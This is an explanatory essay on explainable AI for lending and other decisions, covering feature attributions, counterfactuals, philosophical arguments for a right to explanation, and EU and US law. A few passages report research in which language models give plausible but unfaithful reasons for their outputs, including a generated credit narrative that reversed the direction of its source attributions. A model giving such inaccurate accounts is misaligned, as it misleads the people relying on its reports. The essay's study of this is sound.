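# Explainable AI as a requirement for decisions made with AI, and the ethics of relying on AI recommendations

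## What it means to explain a decision made with AI

Explainable AI is a field of research, and increasingly of law, about how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most for AI-supported decisions, which are decisions about a person made by an AI system or by a human using its recommendation. Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and armies make such decisions. The practice is already common in lending. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54 percent of the financial firms surveyed were piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting or had already deployed it.

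### A refused loan

An invented loan applicant has debts of 11,000 and one year in her job. A bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.61. The bank approves loans only for scores above 0.72, so it refuses her. A typical applicant, with debts of 4,000 and eight years in the job, scores 0.80. Changing only her debts to 4,000 would raise her score to 0.75, and changing only her time in the job to eight years would raise it to 0.70. Here the bank is the decision-maker and the applicant is the affected person.

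Suppose the model is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The bank can still give her a post hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards by a method separate from the model's own computation.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For this applicant, it would split the 0.19 gap between her score and the typical applicant's into 0.12 for her debts and 0.07 for her short time in the job. Each share is the average of the input's effect when it is changed first and its effect when it is changed second.

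A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been 4,000 instead of 11,000.

The bank could also replace the black box with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow in full. An example is a scorecard on which an applicant gets two points for debts under 5,000 and one point for five or more years in the job, and needs at least two points for approval. She would get no points, and anyone with the card could see why the bank refused her.

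The counterfactual form comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan on £45,000. They argued that such a statement describes how a decision depends on facts outside the model, so nobody has to convey the millions of variables inside it. Ideally, it names the smallest change that would have altered the decision. For the applicant in this report, that is presumably some level of debt between 4,000 and 11,000. But the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to know, because people can change only some of their circumstances. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that marks people down for their age, which they can't change, though they may be able to cancel a credit card.

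### When the reasons are model output too

Suppose the bank now gives the same file to a large language model, which generates text, and asks for a credit memo. The memo recommends refusal and gives two reasons, high existing debts and a short employment record. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* lists drafting credit memos among the most piloted uses of generative AI. The same survey found that 27 percent of institutions were piloting the technology to gather information for credit decisions, though none had fully deployed it for that purpose.

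The memo is easier to read than a list of decimals, and it mentions both of the inputs that matter. But the attribution above was produced by running the scoring model on altered inputs and measuring how the score changed, whereas nobody measured anything to produce the memo. Its reasons came from the same kind of text generation as its recommendation, so they may also need explaining. This applies both to reasons given after an answer and to a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes out before its final answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, proposes calling such text "exoplanations" because it stands outside the process it appears to describe.

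Researchers distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility as a separate quality, meaning how well the explanation helps readers do what they set out to do. Plausibility depends on who is reading. In an example from *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), technical vocabulary convinces a lay reader, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

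A written explanation of a credit score can contradict the analysis it is based on. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a scoring system that computed feature attributions and passed the strongest ones to a language model, which turned them into prose. In one case they audited, the prose described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions had scored all three as lowering it. A loan officer who saw only the prose could not have noticed the error. This is a single documented failure of a small, dated model (2.7 billion parameters), so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

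According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), language models reliably restate a ranking of factors when given the ranking and a strict format for the answer. Without the ranking, they may pick factors that are plausible for credit risk in general but do not reflect the scoring model being explained.

The invented memo is a harder case still, because there the language model itself makes the recommendation. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) studied much the same situation. They gave three small open models real loan files and asked for a probability of repayment with a brief explanation. They also asked the models which way each input would push the result. The models' accounts often failed to match the attributions the researchers measured for the same models.

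Such reasons still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that one model predicted another model's behavior better when it had that model's explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore seem to be faithful to varying degrees, and the loan officer cannot tell from the memo how faithful its explanation is.

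### One decision, a whole system, and a defence

The four scores in the loan case also show why explaining one decision differs from explaining a system. Cutting debts from 11,000 to 4,000 raises the refused applicant's score by 0.14, from 0.61 to 0.75. For someone with eight years in the job, the same cut adds only 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.80. An accurate explanation of her case, which researchers call a local explanation, therefore does not describe how the model treats everyone else. An accurate description of the whole model can also fail to explain a single case. Górski notes that a model may put half its weight on income over all cases while credit history decides a particular one. The points card avoids this problem because the same card describes both the system and each decision it produces.

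The word "explainability" covers all of this and more. The law firm Debevoise, in Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), distinguishes five meanings for generative AI:

- process explainability, about which steps people and the AI each took;
- design explainability, about the model's purpose, training and main features;
- data explainability, about the data that went into training and operating it;
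- rationale explainability, about the main drivers of one decision;
- model explainability, about the inner mechanism that produced the output.

The firm thinks a refused mortgage applicant needs to know the main drivers of the decision but not its mechanism, which a human loan officer could not supply either. The list can be useful even to readers who disagree, because people who demand or promise "explainability" rarely specify which kind they mean. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the 13 banks that took part in workshops with European supervisors defined explainability in a variety of ways.

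All five meanings concern how an output came about. A justification instead gives reasons that show a decision was right under the applicable rules, whatever process produced it. For the refused loan, the justification would be roughly that the debt figure is correct, that debts of that size bear on her ability to repay, and that the bank's lending policy is lawful and calls for refusal. Górski compares this with what people expect from a judge, which is reasons that stand up in law rather than a record of which neurons fired while the judge was thinking.

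An accurate account of what caused a decision may not justify it. Suppose an attribution showed that the applicant's age contributed heavily to her refusal. That explanation might be perfectly faithful, and it would be strong evidence that the bank had no good defence. Conversely, the language model's memo could give a sound argument for refusal that has little to do with what produced the recommendation.

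Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's reasons as arguments for a human to check. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. I think these claims are compatible, because what a reader needs from an explanation depends on what the reader wants to do. A loan officer weighing the memo's case can check the debts against the file and the refusal against the lending policy, so the cause of the recommendation hardly matters to that task. The applicant needs the true cause to plan her next application. Suppose the scoring model made the decision, and a language model wrote an explanation that attributed it to her short time in the job. She could wait seven years, apply again with the same debts and a score of 0.70, and be refused again.

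### Who asks, and what for

The decision-maker mostly wants to know when to trust the output. Staff over-rely on AI when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an explanation might help them notice the error. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. A radiologist wanted the software to flag scans on which it might perform poorly, for instance because they differed from its training data. Experienced clinicians preferred short signals they could compare with their own judgment, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from.

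The bank staff in the same study had to deal with customers after their systems approved or refused loans. One banker wanted to know how to turn a refusal into an approval: "Which levers do I need to pull?" Another had seen two very similar clients get opposite results and could only apologize. Only five of the 16 participants worked in finance, so the study can't show how common this is, but it suggests that "the decision-maker" may be an institution whose own employees understand the decision no better than the applicant does.

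According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what would bring a better result next time. The last of these is recourse, and the counterfactual about her debts provides it. Contestability, her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have the bank reverse it, requires more. If she had already paid off 7,000 and the bank's records were out of date, the counterfactual would show her which figure to dispute. It would not tell her whether the model gives debts too much weight, or whether 0.72 is a reasonable threshold. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine the ways an algorithmic decision can go wrong and ask which of them a counterfactual helps to detect.

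An auditor, who may work for a regulator or for the bank itself, looks for faults, and many faults show up only across a large number of decisions. Lee and colleagues interviewed a crew member at a multinational chain who wondered why the scheduling software always put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one shift would not have answered that question. In lending, an auditor might compare applicants who differ only in age or address. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) adds that auditors should be able to reconstruct what a system did without privileged access from its vendor. Much of this checking does not happen. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 65 percent of firms reported not monitoring their AI models for bias or discrimination.

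An explanation that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. For example, a table of attributions may help a developer find a bug without helping the applicant understand the decision. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, points out that even an interpretable model does not automatically meet the recipient's needs.

### Why people began to demand explanations

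There are three reasons for the demand for explanations. First, models became too complex to follow, sometimes even for the institutions that run them. A few of the 13 banks in the European workshops seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reach results. Second, companies had commercial reasons to keep their models secret. In the American *Loomis* case, as Górski recounts, the courts accepted that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could remain a trade secret where a separate rationale for the decision existed. Third, the decisions matter a great deal to the people they concern. In the Netherlands, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families in childcare benefit cases, and the authorities relied on the results without knowing how the tools had reached them. In the Cambridge survey, 56 percent of regulators named opacity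 and lack of explainability as a top risk of AI in finance.

People who share these worries disagree about the remedy. Some think decision-makers owe affected people an explanation, and some laws now impose versions of that duty. Others go further and would allow only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Others care more about whether a system has proved reliable in tests than about whether anyone can explain it. Some expect generative models to explain their own recommendations. Others, including Górski, put justification and the chance to challenge a decision ahead of a technical account of the model. The choice between these views depends heavily on four disputed questions: whether explanations added afterwards accurately describe how the model works, whether a generative model's stated reasons produced its answer, whether explanations help people decide better, and who is responsible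 when people follow an AI recommendation.

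## The view that people are owed an explanation

People who hold this view think that decision-makers wrong the people affected by a serious decision if they don't explain it, whatever the law requires. Much of the philosophical debate responds to Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021), which opens with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police officers arrest Josef K. on his thirtieth birthday but can't tell him why. He never learns the charge or the rules of the process, and the authorities execute him on the eve of his thirty-first birthday.

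Vredenburgh describes a broadly similar case in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model behind it was complex and belonged to an outside firm, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had colleagues among those fired, asked how anyone could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

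K. can't show that he is innocent, and he could not have stayed out of trouble by obeying rules he didn't know. An unexplained decision puts people in the same position even when it is correct. This is true whether software or an office of clerks makes the decision, so Vredenburgh's argument covers both.

### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh needs to show more than that explanations are useful, because many things would be good for people that nobody has a duty to provide. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. To count as rights, such limits must meet three conditions. They must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. They must be necessary, meaning that they protect the interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden they impose must be tolerable,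 meaning that nobody, including the decision-maker, could reasonably reject them.

The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan ahead to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The refused loan applicant from the previous section would want to have some say in what lenders may count against borrowers, to know how to qualify next time, and to have the bank correct any errors in her file. Planning depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years paying off debts if the next application can also be refused because of a mistake that nobody will correct.

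Vredenburgh argues that people have a weighty claim to explanations only from hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, a few people make rules for many others and apply them with some discretion, and knowledge of how the institution works is scattered among departments. An institution is unavoidable if it exercises coercive or manipulative power that people can't escape, or if it distributes goods so important that people can't realistically do without them. Such an institution can legitimately punish people only if they had a chance to comply with its rules, and competition for its benefits is fair only if everyone is about equally able to find out what the rules reward.

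Whether a particular bank qualifies depends on the society around it. Credit matters more, for instance, where people on low incomes need it to pay for education. Vredenburgh leaves open exactly how much of economic life the requirement covers, so on her argument an applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation in some countries than in others.

### What the bank would have to tell her

Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanations in terms of rules, rather than a right to learn the decision-maker's actual motives or to see how one particular output came about. She distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it in this case. A causal explanation states what people generally have to do to bring about the outcome that the rules reward.

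A normative explanation of the refused loan would be that the bank lends only when the estimated chance of repayment is above 0.72, and that it treats heavy debts and a short time in the job as signs of risk, together with its grounds for doing so. The applicant could then object to the rule or to its use in her case. From a causal explanation she would learn what helps people like her repay loans, and from a counterfactual explanation only how to change the model's output. The causal and counterfactual explanations can differ when a rule relies on a proxy. In Vredenburgh's example, a university that knows which facilities count towards a ranking can build them and rise in the ranking without making its students any better off.

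Evidence about a decision is not always a substitute for an explanation of it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though no employer had explained anything to Behm. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what the red score meant or that they could complain about it. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer read the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know the employer's reasons to see that they are bad.

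The remaining condition concerns the burden on decision-makers, which creates a dilemma for the right to an explanation. A short general explanation takes little work to produce, but it may be too crude to help anyone. A detailed explanation fitted to each person might help, but the decision-maker would have to gather a great deal of information to produce it. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe only a high-level description of their rules, together with access to free experts and advocates who can help people use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. Such an adviser knows the institution in general and can spot a pattern across many clients, which takes less work than preparing a full report on every decision.

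Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. Robodebt, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the system attributed income to them in periods when they had earned almost nothing, and then demanded money back. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without knowing more about how the system had handled their own files.

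Robodebt's rule was simple, but the hard cases are models with no simple rule to publish. For those, Vredenburgh would let the complex model decide and use a simpler approximation to explain its decisions. She describes such explanations as possible and cheap. This is the weakest step in her argument, because it is much easier to produce a simple set of rules than to be sure that they describe the model. She accepts that a misleading simplification can give people an illusion of understanding. When a high-stakes decision concerns a harm or an entitlement, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. When it concerns a benefit that people compete for, she would tolerate a rougher explanation, as long as it leaves the competitors equally well placed.

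### Explanations owed to the public

In the arguments so far, the decision-maker owes an explanation to the affected person. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), argues that the decision-maker owes it mainly to the political community as a whole. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. AI lets fewer people exercise more of this power. For example, the head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another.

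Lazar argues that, even when the results are good, such power is acceptable only if its holders also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. Both requirements depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the holders meet them. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables through a secret random process and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The stranger may be a constable, but nobody can establish it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

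On this view, citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data went into it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would flip its answer, and who authorised its use. They don't need an account of every decision, as long as the decision-maker can give one on request. The information doesn't always have to go to the people subject to the decision. An army using AI against an enemy owes the enemy no explanation, but it owes a confidential one to the representatives of the civilians in whose name it fights.

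Lazar's argument applies most directly to governments and to companies that do a government's work, such as online platforms that enforce copyright law. Lazar allows that the full procedural standards may not apply to an ordinary lender, because it exercises power with the community's permission but not on its behalf. The argument therefore supports the loan applicant's claim to an explanation less strongly than it would a welfare claimant's.

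Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, develops the argument that the public is owed an explanation, and warns about explanations addressed to individuals. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, perhaps by giving up alcohol or moving house. The advice may be accurate and gives the parents a way to keep their child, but it also gives the state power over their private lives, because they can't question the advice and dare not ignore it. Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system to the public by standards that citizens have settled politically. Her example of a system without such a justification is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government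 revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It showed the students no evidence and did not say how it was using the tool, so the public couldn't judge the policy either.

### Trust after consent

Private companies, unlike governments, usually have customers who clicked "I agree". Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), derive the right from that consent. Consent is normally valid only if people know roughly what they are consenting to. A company that uses machine learning often can't tell them, because it doesn't yet know what the system will infer from their data or how the system will change as new data arrive. Kim and Routledge argue that consent can still be meaningful if the company's request for it works like a promise, in which the company invites trust and commits itself to following the rules. But the customer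 needs some reason to believe the promise, and the company can provide one by being prepared to explain itself afterwards.

Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation, and everyone whose data a company continues to use has a right to an updating explanation. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and her husband applied for Apple's credit card when it launched in August 2019. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. This did not explain her limit, and a model can discriminate by gender even if gender is not one of its inputs. In Kim and Routledge's view, compensation alone would not have been enough, because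 without an explanation nobody can tell what needs correcting or who should correct it, and a genuine apology includes an account of what happened.

The updating explanation resembles consent in medicine. A patient who agrees to have tissue removed has not agreed to every later use of it in research, and should be able to refuse such a use when it comes up. Customers' trust in a company should also rise or fall with new evidence, so they need to be told what the company has done with their data.

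Kim and Routledge also show what an explanation could look like for a model that simply adds up weighted factors:

score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

A general explanation would name the factors with the largest weights. An explanation of one decision would name the factors for which the weight multiplied by the person's own value is largest. The length of an applicant's credit history might carry only a moderate weight and still matter a great deal because her history is unusually short. The bank in the loan example could not use this method unchanged, because in its model the effect of debts depends on how long the applicant has been in her job, so debts have no single weight. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that such models are harder to explain, and they leave it to further research to determine what would make a good explanation of them.

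By their own account, the right loses much of its basis wherever decision-makers don't need consent or can justifiably act without it. Tax offices and police forces don't ask for consent. Trust therefore better supports claims against companies, and Lazar's argument about power better supports claims against the state.

### The same duty for human decisions

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) argue in *Explanation and agency* that automated decisions as such do not give people a special right to an explanation, a claim they call the symmetry thesis. In their example, an overworked doctor phones a patient, tells her that she has a heart problem and needs surgery, and explains nothing. The patient has as much reason to complain as she would if software had produced the diagnosis. In any case, automated decisions always involve people, who chose the system's data and thresholds and decided to rely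 on it.

In its place, Jongepier and Keymolen defend a general right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect us and that we don't understand. This right protects what they call core deliberative agency, a person's ability to form and carry out important plans for her own reasons. A patient who doesn't know why her doctor recommends surgery can't properly decide whether to have it, refuse it or get a second opinion. The right holds only where the missing knowledge is important and somebody is responsible for providing it. The patient needs reasons. An account of which brain processes led the doctor to say "surgery" would be no use to her, and neither would a purely technical account of the software.

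A bank therefore can't escape the duty by having a loan officer sign off on each refusal, and critics can't accuse defenders of this view of holding machines to a higher standard than people. Those critics sometimes reply that humans are opaque too, since the reasons people give are often rationalisations. Lazar answers that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking, by showing which procedure and evidence they used, what rationale they offered and who had the authority to decide.

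### Can an automated system supply reasons?

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts most of the motives for wanting explanations but doubts that automated systems can satisfy them. She holds that explaining an event means, at least in part, identifying something that made a difference to it, at a level of detail that suits the person asking. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Knowing this may be enough for the applicant to plan. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she has to know why loan history counts. It might be a good sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely go along with being well off. Taylor says the applicant is then asking for the reason behind the decision, and she compares looking for reasons in an automated system to asking a cloud why it rained on you.

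With complex systems, it may also be impossible to find out reliably even which factors made a difference. And if people were entitled to all this information, institutions would have to submit to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries and bank managers. Taylor concludes that it would be better to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. On this view, consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system, regardless of how it reaches its decisions.

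The best reply is that the applicant is asking for the bank's reasons. Someone at the bank chose to use loan history, or chose a model that uses it, and can be asked to defend that choice. Taylor considers whether a system might have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but objects that companies usually hide those reasons too. A right to explanation would override that secrecy, so the secrecy is hardly an argument against the right. Her objection still has some force where the bank adopted a factor only because it predicted repayment in past data and nobody knows why it did. The bank can then tell the applicant that its decision rests on a correlation, which she could challenge.

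The other two difficulties are more serious for some systems than for others. Rerunning the refused loan application with lower debts is enough to show that the debts made a difference, but this kind of test is much harder with a system that reads thousands of social media posts. Vredenburgh's high-level rules would also be less of a burden on institutions than the complete account that Taylor has in mind. Judging by outcomes has its own weakness, which Taylor partly concedes by saying it is unclear how well information about outcomes would serve individual autonomy. Statistics on thousands of loans might show that a bank treats some group badly, but an applicant could not learn from them that the bank had refused her over debts she had already paid off.

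### When explaining makes decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, raise a newer objection to the appeal to self-advocacy. An explanation can serve this interest, they point out, only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers must discover the right criteria as they go, and that requiring full explanations there would systematically make decisions worse. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny the right in most cases.

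A committee choosing the first director of a new research institute may not know what it is looking for until it has met several candidates. If it had to commit to published criteria beforehand, it would have to ignore what it learned from the interviews, but if it writes down its reasons afterwards, the rejected candidates have nothing to check them against. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems.

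Lending looks less open-ended than this. The bank knows before it trains any model that a good borrower is one who repays, even if it needs the model to find out which facts about people predict repayment. Vredenburgh also limits the right to an explanation to institutions that run largely on shared rules, where many of the criteria are already fixed. But the objection does weaken her proposal to use a complex model to make decisions and simpler rules to explain them. The simpler the rules, the greater the risk that they give a false account of what drove the decision, which would make the explanation unreliable. Her remaining option is to accept less accuracy where the stakes are high and argue that the loss is tolerable. That may be reasonable, because a systematic loss of accuracy can still be small, and its size will vary with the kind of decision.

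*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) answers objections from accuracy more directly. It argues that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of how good the final results will be, because people have to oversee the model and answer for what it does. When they can't do that well, adding a more accurate system may leave everyone worse off. The paper proposes keeping AI out of roles in which it largely replaces the decision-maker and leaves humans to check its outputs. People who use an opaque system in a more limited role can still explain the decisions they make with it. It is less clear whether this proposal preserves the right to an explanation in open-ended settings, since the hiring committee would face its problem even without AI.

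Cordasco and Véliz still hold that full explanations are sometimes due on other grounds, namely legality, fairness and trust. Fairness and trust would probably still support Hansson's complaint about her credit limit. On hiring, their view differs less from Vredenburgh's in practice than it first appears, because she too thinks an employer can wait to justify its selection process until there is evidence of unfairness.

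## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

Lenders in the European Union and the United States already have legal duties to explain AI-supported decisions, and more duties to explain such decisions take effect between November 2026 and December 2027. These duties differ mainly in how much the decision-maker must explain and whether they still apply when a human makes the final decision.

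### The European right to "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

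Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation among the safeguards people should have for automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But recitals only guide the reading of the articles, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The strongest basis for one was Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

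In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice decided who owes this information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender usually could not give one because it would not know how the score was calculated. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the judgment left open how much an agency then has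 to explain.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a decision-maker must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying any more. It had essentially said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

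In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough, and its ruling became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the formula for the score, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her indicated very good credit,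 while the assessment used to turn her down had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a way that lets her understand which data it used. The Court derived this mainly from the purpose of the right. People who don't know the reasons for a decision can't properly comment on it or contest it, and Article 22 entitles them to do both. (Górski's complaint about technical explanations is that they fail to serve this kind of purpose.)

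Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. Complex calculations don't excuse a company from explaining the decision. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

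The ruling also requires the explanation to be faithful. If the rating that led to CK losing her contract differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency has to explain the difference. A plausible account of equal weighting is not enough. But she would find it hard to check whether the explanation is true. She can see her own data under another part of Article 15, but the Court did not give her an automatic right to the other customers' scores that the expert wanted to use as a check.

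If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country can't decide the outcome in advance. By then CK, whose case concerned a contract worth 120 euros a year, had spent more than five years trying to enforce a ruling she had already won.

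The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22. The new text would list when organisations may take solely automated decisions, and would specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. This would make it easier for lenders to automate decisions, but it would keep the paragraph on human intervention and contesting the decision, on which the Court based much of its argument for explanations.

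### European credit law and the AI Act

The GDPR right is only certain to apply when the decision is solely automated, which leaves a large gap. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap for ordinary consumer loans. Article 18(8) applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a member of staff took the decision. It gives the consumer the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment from the lender, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

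Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a wider right, which covers decisions based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the act's Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the decision-maker for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. The company that built the system does not have to answer such requests, but it must give the decision-maker the information needed to answer them.

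Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. For a consumer loan, the GDPR and the credit directive together probably provide most of that right. The article should matter more to someone like a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI system's ranking, because job applicants have no equivalent of the credit directive.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III, the only ones Article 86 covers, is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is one of these uses.

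Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so on a literal reading people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in a postponed section. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can yet invoke a right that depends on that classification. The supplier's duty to provide the information needed for an explanation is also postponed, which makes the later date more workable. On the other hand, lawmakers could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it, which supports the literal reading. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a cautious decision-maker would answer requests now.

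### Specific reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot merely say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed from its internal policies. The duty is the same for human and automated decisions, as Jongepier and Keymolen think it should be.

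Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. For scoring systems, it suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and another uses the average for all applicants. These methods suit a system that awards separate points for each factor, unlike the bank's model in the loan example.

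In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued a circular telling lenders that they may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a note, the bureau warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on its sample form if that did not reflect the real reason.

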